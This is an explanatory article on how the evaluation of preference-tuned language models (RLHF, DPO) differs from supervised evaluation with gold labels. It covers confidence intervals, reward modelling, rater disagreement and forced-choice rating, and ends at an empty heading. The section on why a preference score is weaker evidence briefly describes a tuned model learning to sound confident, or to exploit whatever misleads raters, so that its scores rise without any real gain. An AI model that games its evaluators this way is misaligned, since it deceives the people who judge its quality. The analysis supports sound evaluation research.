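# Why evaluating RLHF-aligned language models differs from evaluating supervised models with ground-truth labels

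## How models are scored against labels, and how preference tuning works

Evaluation in machine learning measures how well a trained model does the task it was built for. For most of the field's history, evaluators could check a model's outputs against known correct answers. A supervised model learns from examples that people have labelled, such as photographs with the name of the object in them, and evaluators then test it on new examples and count how often its output matches the label. This method only partly suits large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models partly on judgements about which of two responses is better, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and much of what users request, such as a consoling letter or a short poem, has no single right answer. Evaluators report percentages for both kinds of model, but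 what a percentage means depends on how they measured it.

### Testing on held-out labels

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the usual test of a supervised model to DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. DARPA had funded projects that made ambitious promises about machine translation and object recognition, and it needed to know whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combines a narrowly defined problem, public training data, and a score on data that the competitors have not seen. MNIST, a classic benchmark, follows this format. The model must identify the digit in a small grey image, and current methods get about 99.87% of the images right.

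Practitioners call the procedure the holdout method. The developer splits a labelled dataset, trains the model on one part and keeps the other part, the test set, away from training altogether. For each test item the evaluator compares the model's output with the gold label, the one recorded answer that counts as correct even where labellers disagreed over it. The error rate on the test set is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

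where $f$ is the model, $n$ the number of test items, $x_i$ the input of item $i$, $y_i$ its gold label and $f(x_i)$ the model's output. The function $\ell$ (the evaluation metric) returns 0 when output and label match and 1 when they differ. Accuracy is one minus this error rate.

The evaluator cares less about these $n$ items than about the cases the model will meet later. The quantity of interest is the expected error,

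$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),\, Y)\big]$$

where $X$ and $Y$ stand for a new input and its label, drawn at random from the source that supplied the test items, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all such draws. Nobody can compute $R(f)$ directly, since that would take an endless supply of labelled cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for using the test-set error as an estimate of it. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; the items must be independent draws from one and the same source; and there must be enough of them.

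How many is enough depends on the precision required. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary stock of questions. For items scored right or wrong, the standard error (the typical distance between the sample's score and the true one) is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

with $\bar{s}$ the share of items that the model got right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If an evaluator drew many test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many items.

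The formula assumes that the items are independent, but test items are often related. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage tends to get several questions wrong. When Miller corrected for this, the standard error for a model on DROP roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

Held-out labels also make it possible to detect overfitting. A model with enough parameters can memorise its training set, including mislabelled items, and score close to 100% on it while learning little that applies to new cases. Training accuracy alone doesn't show this. If the same model scores 85% on the test set, whose labels it had no chance to memorise, the gap between the two scores indicates overfitting.

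A test set gives less protection the more it is reused. A developer who looks at the test score, adjusts the model and tests again has let information from the test set into the design. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the data "can never be a true test set again in the strictest sense". *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that this kind of reuse can lead to overfitting to the test set, and gave a procedure that limits this overfitting. If a developer fixes $k$ models in advance and tests them all on $n$ items, the worst-case gap between score and true error grows only with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. When each model depends on the scores of the ones before it, the guarantee becomes exponentially worse in $k$ and no longer limits the gap once $k$ reaches $n$, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions,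 and actions* (2021).

In practice, reusing test sets has done less harm than the theory suggests. Researchers built new test sets for two widely used image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by the original methods and ran the published models on them. Scores generally fell, but *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes the effect of reuse itself as limited to non-existent, since models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one. This check was possible because anyone could collect and label new images.

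### Preference tuning, step by step

Preference tuning means training a language model on comparisons between responses. RLHF is its best-known form, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT as the canonical recipe. Training starts with a base model, which has learned from a vast amount of web text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model does little except continue text. When Lambert gave a strong one the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and fragments of website text. A model that had gone through the later stages of training named Bush, added his dates in office and stopped.

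In the recipe's first step, people write good responses to a range of prompts, roughly 10,000 in all, and the developer trains the base model to reproduce these demonstrations token by token. This is still supervised learning, with each next token of the demonstration as the label. The model learns to answer a question instead of continuing the text, but it gets no information about which of two decent answers is better.

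That information comes from preference comparisons. The demonstration-trained model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Rating interfaces differ, and Anthropic's early version used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. For training, its researchers kept only which response the rater preferred, not how strongly. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

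Raters cannot sit beside the model and judge each of the many responses it produces in training, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, connects those numbers to the votes:

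$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$. On the right, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number $z$ to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The scale therefore has no point at which a response becomes acceptable or true.

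Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose, $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, and $\log$ the natural logarithm. If the chosen response leads by two points the loss is about 0.13; if it trails by two points the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly larger.

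Everything up to this point is supervised learning. The reward model has inputs (a prompt with two responses) and labels (the votes). Its developer can hold back some comparisons, measure how often the model scores the chosen response higher, and put a confidence interval around the result. That accuracy estimates how often the model's scores match raters' choices, not how often it identifies a correct answer, because, as Lambert points out, the chosen response is often just the better of those on offer, and every response in a comparison may be wrong.

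In the last step the language model practises against the reward model. It writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

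Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, which assigns probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response $y$ to a prompt $x$; $D$ is the set of prompts; and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step. The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaged over the same prompts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the model's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes $\log 10$, about 2.3, to that average. The developer sets $\beta$, and lowering it lets the model move further from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to raise its score. Without some such limit, the model is prone to overoptimisation, in which the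 score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal tuned model and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Real training only approximates it, but it describes the target exactly. The ideal tuned model is the starting model with each response reweighted by its score, and if two responses to a prompt have equal scores, they gain or lose in the same proportion even if one is true and the other false.

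The error formula for the holdout method compares each output with a recorded answer, $y_i$. A prompt in this last step has no such answer, so the tuned model can't be scored the way a supervised one is. Its response may never have been written before, and it receives a predicted vote instead of a label. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course, Lambert describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", and his example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. An evaluator can hold back a prompt like that from training, but there is no correct poem to compare with the model's response.

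Developers have since varied the recipe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, dispenses with the separate reward model. Its inventors turned the exact solution around so that it expresses the score through the two models' probabilities, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels, which leaves

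$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The developer trains the language model directly on the recorded comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the starting model's. This procedure is simpler and takes less compute, but it uses the same votes.

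Many public datasets use AI feedback, in which a strong language model compares the responses in place of a person, sometimes under a written set of principles, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI. Some developers also skip the comparison. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models from 2025, the chosen responses came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family, so the "preference" in the data records which model wrote each response.

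Recent recipes also add a stage for checkable tasks such as mathematics, where a program can test the final answer and supply the reward. This check serves as something close to a gold label. Current assistants are therefore trained on correctness for checkable tasks and on preference for much of the rest.

### 85% accuracy and a 55% win rate

Suppose a supervised classifier gets 850 of 1,000 held-out items right. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 1.13 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±2.2 points, from 82.8% to 87.2%. Now suppose raters compare responses from a new language model and an older one on 1,000 prompts, with no ties, and prefer the new model's response 550 times, a win rate of 55%. The same formula gives a standard error of 1.57 points and an interval of about ±3.1 points, from 51.9% to 58.1%. The second interval is wider only because $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$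 is largest near one half, not because the raters were careless. The whole interval is above 50%, which is decent evidence that these raters tend to prefer the new model's responses.

| | Classifier | New language model |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 labelled cases | 1,000 comparisons |
| Score | 85% accuracy | 55% win rate |
| 95% interval | ±2.2 points | ±3.1 points |
| What the score estimates | How often the output matches the label on new cases from the same source | How often raters from the same pool would choose this model over the other on similar prompts |

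The same arithmetic applies to preference votes, under the same conditions. If 20 raters supplied 50 comparisons each, the votes are clustered by rater, as DROP questions are clustered by passage, so the correct interval is probably wider than ±3.1 points.

Accuracy and win rate, however, measure different things. An accuracy of 85% estimates how often the classifier is correct, to the extent that the labels are correct. A win rate of 55% between two language models is possible whether both answer every factual question correctly or both answer every one wrongly, with one writing more agreeable prose.

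In measurement theory, reliability is how consistently a repeated measurement gives the same result. The confidence interval addresses part of it. Some of the variation comes from the choice of questions and some from the language model, which samples its words and may answer the same question differently on a second run. Miller calculates that, for right-or-wrong questions of evenly spread difficulty, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third. More repetition can cut it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

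Validity is how far a measurement captures the property it is said to measure, and collecting more comparisons does not ensure it. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades because they cannot observe traits such as intelligence or extraversion directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same concern to claims about what language models can do. Gold labels do not ensure validity either. Even if every answer is scored correctly, a set of school arithmetic problems may be a poor guide to "mathematical reasoning". *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found widespread gaps in the grounds for believing that they measure what they are meant to measure.

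Freiesleben and Zezulka follow the school of thought that treats validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. In their scheme, a measurement plus certain assumptions yields an inference. In the example, the sampling conditions are the only assumptions needed to infer from the 55% that "raters like these prefer the new model on prompts like these." To conclude that "the new model is more often correct," an evaluator must also assume that these raters tend to choose the correct response when only one of the two is correct. That assumption is an empirical claim about the raters, and testing it requires questions whose answers are known by other means.

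## What ground truth is, and which questions have it

A question has ground truth if the standard for a correct answer doesn't depend on what the model answers or who judges it. A gold label is only a record of the answer the evaluator treats as correct, so it can be wrong, as when a labeller mistakes a husky for a wolf. Questions without ground truth can also have gold labels, as when three people vote on whether a joke is funny and the evaluator records the majority's answer.

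The question "What is 17 times 23?" has a fixed answer, 391, which anyone with a calculator can check in seconds.

The question "Here are 400 lines of code that process refunds. Can this program ever pay the same refund twice?" also has a fixed answer, since either some sequence of events makes the program pay twice or none does. But a rater with ten minutes and no training in programming cannot find it, and an experienced programmer may get it wrong. Such a rater tends to judge something else, such as how thorough the explanation looks.

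The prompt "Suggest a subject line for an email that moves Thursday's meeting to Friday" has several acceptable answers, such as "Meeting now on Friday" and "Thursday's meeting: new date". A subject line that gives the new day as Wednesday is still wrong, and careful raters would agree.

A user might ask a model, "My father has dementia and keeps asking where my mother is. She died two years ago. Should I tell him every time?" Careful raters may agree on all the facts and still disagree about the answer because their values differ. One puts honesty first, while another wants to spare the father fresh grief.

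A single response can raise more than one of these problems. A reply to the dementia question might recommend gentle evasion, which is open to dispute, and also misstate what a drug does, which is a factual error. Asking which properties of a response have ground truth is therefore more useful than sorting whole prompts into types.

### Rater error and legitimate variation

When two raters disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or both may have answered reasonably. The votes look the same either way, but a mistaken rater will usually withdraw the vote when shown the error. Someone who accepted 381 as the product of 17 and 23, for example, will do so after seeing the multiplication worked out. A rater who would tell the father the truth has no comparable reason to change their vote.

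Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, trace legitimate variation to two faults in raters' instructions. Instructions are ambiguous when they give too little information to settle on one interpretation, and vague when they do not specify where to draw a line. In their example of ambiguity, raters judge whether the statement "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may know the word as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The instructions would be vague if raters had to judge whether a comment was "toxic" without being told how rude it has to be.

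An item with more than one reasonable answer is indeterminate. If the evaluator nonetheless records one gold label for it, a model that gives another reasonable answer loses the point. Guerdan and colleagues write the difference as

$$M = P(\hat{Y} = Y_{\text{gold}}), \qquad M^* = P(\hat{Y} \in V)$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y_{\text{gold}}$ the gold label, and $V$ the set of answers that are correct under at least one reasonable reading of the instructions. $M$ is the usual accuracy and $M^*$ the performance that the evaluator wants to know. In an experiment on artificial data, $M$ came out below $M^*$, and the gap widened as the share of indeterminate items grew.

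An evaluator can allow for this without listing every reasonable answer. For example, a model might match the gold label on 80 of 100 test items, where every gold label is a reasonable answer. If a spot check suggests that 10 of the 100 items are indeterminate, up to 10 of the model's 20 misses may also be reasonable answers, so $M^*$ lies between 80% and 90%. If the evaluator also knows which 10 items are indeterminate, and the model missed only 3 of them, the range narrows to between 80% and 83%.

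Identifying those items is harder. Guerdan and colleagues mention the shortcut of treating every item with low rater agreement as indeterminate, but this would wrongly include the refund program, which has a definite answer that raters struggle to find. Evaluators also can't easily drop all indeterminate items, because many people regard judgements of harm and safety as inherently subjective, and models still need to be tested on them.

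### Why a high preference score is weaker evidence than high accuracy

The case for treating the two kinds of score differently rests on three premises.

1. Testing against labels works because the labels define the target and do not depend on the model.
2. The quality sought in preference tuning has no label fixed in advance, so someone has to judge the responses after the model has written them.
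3. The judge in the test resembles the judge in training.

A high win rate or average grade is therefore weaker evidence of quality than high accuracy is of correctness. For example, if raters prefer confident prose, training makes the model sound more confident, and similar raters in the test then give it higher scores whether or not its responses have improved.

An obvious objection to premise 1 is that supervised labels are also human judgements, and often wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were errors, with at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set. Some recent coding and mathematics benchmarks also contain faulty items.

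Wrong labels do less damage than one might expect, as long as they have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. For a yes-or-no task in which a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ gets a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

since it scores a point when model and label are both right and also when both are wrong. With 3.3% label error, a model that is really 95% accurate scores 92.0%, and one that is really 90% accurate scores 87.4%. Both scores are too low, but the better model stays ahead, and it would stay ahead for any error rate below one half.

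Label errors become a problem when models learn them. Northcutt et al. found that larger image networks were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce systematic mistakes in the labels, so correcting the labels could change which network scored best. Premise 1 therefore needs rewording. Labels can be wrong and still support a fair comparison, provided the errors do not favour one of the models.

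This also shows that premise 3 is not unique to preference tuning. The same pool of labellers usually supplies both the training and test labels of a supervised dataset, so a classifier can learn their habits and score higher as a result. But a classifier chooses from a short list of outputs, so it cannot sway a labeller through its wording. A language model can produce a practically unlimited range of texts, and preference tuning has pushed it towards those that this sort of judge likes. The model's phrasing can therefore affect a rater's errors, whereas it cannot affect a label recorded years earlier.

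Label quality differs in degree between supervised and preference-tuned models. Some supervised labels, such as the toxicity scores in content-moderation datasets, are opinions collected in advance, and a program can check a preference-tuned model's arithmetic. The difference in kind is between questions that have ground truth and questions that don't. Northcutt could call a label wrong because the photograph was still available and showed a definite animal. If two raters disagree about what to tell the man with dementia, they have nothing comparable to check their answers against.

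How far the three-premise argument lowers the value of a preference score also depends on what one takes a preference to be.

On one view, preference is itself the standard. A good subject line is one that the people who receive such emails like, and there is no further fact for them to miss. Raters can be wrong only by misclicking or losing concentration. Premise 3 is then harmless and even welcome, because if the judges in testing and training resemble each other and the users, the test measures the right thing. The main worry is whether the raters do resemble the users.

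On another view, a preference is a noisy sign of an underlying quality. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) describes statistical work in this tradition, which treats votes as "bronze" annotations, each with some chance of matching an unseen gold one. Adding raters helps if each is right more often than not. If each rater independently picks the better of two responses 60% of the time, a majority of nine picks it 73% of the time. But if something in the responses misleads the raters, so that each picks the better one only 40% of the time, a majority of nine picks it 27% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure further. The three-premise argument is strongest in this second case, because preference tuning may have taught the model whatever misleads the raters.

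The remaining view is that several legitimate standards exist at once. Earlier studies found that people from different cultural and demographic backgrounds often rate "toxicity" and "hate speech" differently, and that a single gold label can hide a minority's view entirely. Homan and colleagues therefore aim to measure the spread of responses to a subjective item. On this view, a 55% win rate averages over people who apply different standards, so it shifts with the mix of people in the sample even if nobody changes their mind.

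None of the three views seems right for every question. The refund program fits the second, since the raters' votes are at best a clue to whether the code is sound. The subject line mostly fits the first. The dementia question fits the third. For that question, an evaluator learns more from knowing who preferred which response, and why, than from the vote total.

### What a forced choice leaves out

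Most rating tasks use forced choice, meaning a rater must pick exactly one option even if two seem reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects evaluations that use judge models, which are language models that grade responses in place of people. Before relying on a judge model, an evaluator normally checks it against human raters. Several people rate each item by forced choice, the evaluator turns their votes into a gold label, and the evaluator then chooses the judge model that matches the most gold labels. The paper proposes instead that both people and judge models select every option that could reasonably apply, which it calls a response set.

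The two formats can give quite different pictures of one item. Imagine a comment that raters must mark as toxic or not toxic. Of these raters, 30% think that only "toxic" is reasonable, 40% think that only "not toxic" is, and 30% would accept either. If the undecided raters split evenly under forced choice, the votes come out as

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.45 \\ 0.55 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.30 \\ 0.40 \\ 0.30 \end{pmatrix}$$

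The column on the right shows the three groups of raters, and the matrix gives the probability that each group votes "toxic" (top row) or "not toxic" (bottom row). The majority vote is "not toxic", but 60% of the raters would accept "toxic" as a reasonable label. A moderator who wants to remove anything most people could reasonably call toxic should therefore remove this comment.

Nobody can recover the raters' response sets from the votes alone. A group in which 45% firmly say "toxic" and 55% firmly say "not toxic" produces the same 45 to 55 split. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that response sets can be recovered from forced-choice votes only if the task is fully specified, meaning that its options and instructions cover the case in which a rater finds more than one answer reasonable. A "maybe" option does this if raters are instructed to use it whenever both yes and no are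 defensible.

Preference comparisons have the same weakness when the rater cannot declare a tie, as in Anthropic's early interface. The 550 wins in 1,000 comparisons from the earlier example could come from 550 raters who clearly preferred the new model and 450 who clearly preferred the old one, or from 100 who preferred the new model and 900 who saw no difference and split evenly. The win count doesn't distinguish these cases, though the difference matters to a developer deciding whether to replace the old model.

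To see how much this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues took 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, on properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They ran eight commercial models from around 2024 as judges, ten times on each item, under both the forced-choice and the select-all instructions. They then compared choosing a judge model by its agreement with people's forced choices with choosing one by its agreement with their response sets. They measured how well the chosen judge decided which outputs to filter or estimated how many outputs have a certain property.

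On the toxicity task, which used comments from the Civil Comments dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight models and Mistral Small seventh when the standard was human forced choice. When the standard was response sets, Mistral Small ranked first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's.

The size of that loss differs between versions of the paper. An early draft compared five judge models on toxicity and reported a loss of 34.5%. The version that Guerdan and colleagues published at NeurIPS covers nine judge models on the 11 tasks and reports that the usual validation selects judges that perform up to 31% worse. That maximum should not be read as typical, since on some tasks both methods picked the same judge.

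A more serious limit is that the datasets contained only forced choices from people, so nobody knew the human response sets. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume a value for $\beta$, which for the toxicity task is the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". They tried a range of values based on those they measured in the judge models. In the five-model draft, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still the best judge at $\beta = 0$, but Mistral Small overtook it once $\beta$ reached 0.3. They argued in the draft that 0.3 was plausible because the two models closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44. However, the other three had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and how often a model accepts a second answer is indirect evidence of how often a person would.

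The experiment therefore shows that forced choice can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge model, but not how often this happens. The results are sensitive to $\beta$. In the same draft, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic outputs, when an output counted as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. So if one in twenty of the raters who voted "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the estimate could be off by a factor of two.

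Asking people directly would settle this for a given task, and it need not cost much. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate how raters turn response sets into forced choices, and judge models selected with that estimate did almost as well as those selected with complete information. With only forced-choice data, comparing the full spread of votes works better than comparing majority answers. One such measure came close to the response-set method until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3. However, selecting every reasonable option takes raters more thought and may raise the price of each rating.

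### How many raters an item needs

Recording the range of opinion on an item takes more than a handful of raters. If 30% of people hold a minority view, a panel of three will include none of them 34% of the time, a panel of five 17% of the time, and a panel of ten about 3% of the time. Datasets commonly use three to five raters per item, so many show agreement on items that would divide a larger group.

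Homan and colleagues studied how many human ratings are needed to compare two models. No dataset has enough ratings per item to answer this directly, so they simulated one. They fitted probability distributions to real ratings, including those of 107,620 comments, each scored for toxicity by five people on a five-point scale. They then used these distributions to generate artificial human ratings and the outputs of two artificial models. One model drew from the same distribution as the human ratings, so it was ideal by construction, and the other drew from a slightly distorted version. A sound evaluation should detect that the ideal model is better, and the simulation shows how reliably an evaluation with $N$ items and $K$ ratings per item does so.

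For many common metrics, 5 to 10 ratings per item were not enough. For the same total number of ratings, rating fewer items up to 100 times each could give more reproducible results than rating more items a few times each.

 

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measured how often two repetitions of a human study rank the same systems in the same order. For a fixed total number of ratings, studies with one rating on each of $n$ documents were consistently more stable than studies with two on each of $n/2$. The experiment had only three ratings per item, so it could not test panels of 10 or 100 raters.

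The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. A win rate or an average grade is a mean over items. If scores vary between items with variance $\sigma_I^2$, and raters of the same item vary with variance $\sigma_R^2$, then for a total of $B = NK$ independent ratings the variance of that mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{NK} \;=\; \frac{K\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2}{B}$$

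This grows with $K$, so one rating on each of as many items as possible gives the most precise average. But some metrics compare the model with people item by item. One of the main metrics in the simulation by Homan and colleagues averages the distance between the model's output and each item's mean human rating. If the ratings of an item have a standard deviation of one point, the mean of five ratings has a standard error of about 0.45 points, which can easily hide a small difference between two models. With 100 ratings, the standard error falls to 0.1 points.

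A later study from the same two institutions supports this reading. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that, in simulations calibrated on five datasets, many items with few raters each worked best when the metric was agreement with the majority vote. When the metric compared the full spread of responses, fewer items with many more raters worked best, generally more than ten per item. Around 1,000 ratings in total were often enough if divided well, but a much larger number could still give unreliable results if divided badly.

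Even these numbers may be too low, because the simulation by Homan and colleagues treats every rating as coming from a different person. Real raters score many items and bring the same habits, such as strictness, to each one. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds these habits to the simulation. For the item-by-item distance metric, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data, and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. All of these figures come from simulated ratings and depend on the dataset and the metric, so none of them is a general rule. An evaluator who wants only a win rate can spend the budget on more prompts, but finding out which prompts divide people will take panels several times larger than the usual three to five raters.

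## What a human preference between two answers records

Preference datasets often have few votes per item. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, one of the studies that established RLHF for language models, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) usually collected a single vote per pair of responses so that their raters could compare more pairs. The value of a single vote depends on how often another rater would agree with it and on what influences raters besides the quality of the response.

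### How often two raters agree

The raters in that study compared summaries of Reddit posts. They agreed with each other on the better summary 72% of the time in the training data and 73% of the time in the evaluations; chance agreement would be 50%. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other no more often, at 73%. Their agreement was about 65% when both summaries came from the same model, about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person, and about 95% on pairs they had discussed with each other.

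That last figure suggests that many of the disagreements came from oversights. But discussion can also lead people to adopt a common standard, or one person to give way, so the figure doesn't prove that each comparison had a right answer.

In the paper that introduced InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found similar rates of agreement on a much wider range of prompts. The raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who supplied none of it, agreed 77.3% of the time. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so higher agreement does not by itself show that raters are better.

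More recent figures vary with the task. In *HREF* (2024), four university-educated raters judged each pair, and agreement between one rater and the rest averaged 67%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive in only 56% of pairs. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three raters judge each of 400 pairs of replies from dementia-care conversations, and reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. None of these studies repeats the work of 2020 or 2022 with current models, so they can't show whether agreement has risen or fallen since.

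The agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports 72% agreement, using a formula that awards half a point when only one of the two raters calls a tie. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs. They both pick a side on 60 pairs, and pick the same side on 44 of those. Only one of them calls a tie on 30 pairs, and both do on the last 10. Agreement is 73% (44 out of 60) if every pair with a tie is left out, 69% under the half-point formula, and 54% if only identical answers count.

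### The ceiling that disagreement sets

If raters disagree with each other, no reward model or judge model can match all of their votes. To see how close one could come, suppose that in every pair a share $p$ of raters would choose the more popular response, with $p$ the same for all pairs. Two raters who vote independently agree when both choose the more popular response, which has probability $p^2$, or when both choose the other one, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. With an agreement of 73%,

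$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; 2p^2 - 2p + 0.27 = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.46}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

The best possible predictor always picks the response most raters prefer, and it matches a randomly chosen rater's vote 84% of the time. The other 16% count as errors even though it picked the majority's choice each time.

Independence here means that, for a given pair, knowing one rater's vote does not help predict another's. If raters confer, they agree more often than the formula assumes, and the true ceiling is lower than 84%. The ceiling applies only to predictors that see only the prompt and the responses. A predictor that also knew each rater's habits could exceed it.

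The other assumption, that $p$ is the same for every pair, is certainly false. Let $p_i$ be the share of raters who choose the more popular response in pair $i$, and $d_i = 2p_i - 1$ its lead over the other response. Averaging over pairs gives

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d_i^2]}{2}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{1+\mathbb{E}[d_i]}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 73% means the average of $d_i^2$ is 0.46, but the average of $d_i$ can be anywhere between 0.46 and $\sqrt{0.46} \approx 0.68$. The ceiling is therefore between 73% and 84%. It is lowest if raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, because a predictor can then get all of the first group right but only half of the second.

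Real datasets contain both kinds of pair. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters judged 23 pairs, nearly all chosen because language models had disagreed about them, and agreement on single pairs ranged from 40%, a near-even split, to 100%. The summarisation data still give some evidence for a ceiling in the upper part of the range. On a subset of pairs with several votes, Stiennon and colleagues replaced one rater's vote with the majority of three, and agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It should have risen to about 78% if $p$ were the same for every pair and researchers voted like raters, and not at all if every pair were either unanimous or evenly split.

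An evaluator should judge a reward model's accuracy against this ceiling rather than against 100%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of votes by raters whose other votes were in the training data, and 69.6% of votes by raters whose votes were not. An accuracy of 72% would be a failure for a digit classifier, but if the pairs here were comparable with those behind the 72.6% agreement, the best possible score was between about 73% and 84%. The reward models may therefore have been close to the best possible score or more than ten points below it.

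Raters agreed on persuasiveness 56% of the time, so a model can match a single rater's judgement at most 67% of the time. The judge model in *STATe-of-Thoughts* could exceed that limit, at 72%, because it was compared with the majority vote, which is easier to predict than a single rater's.

### Assertive responses

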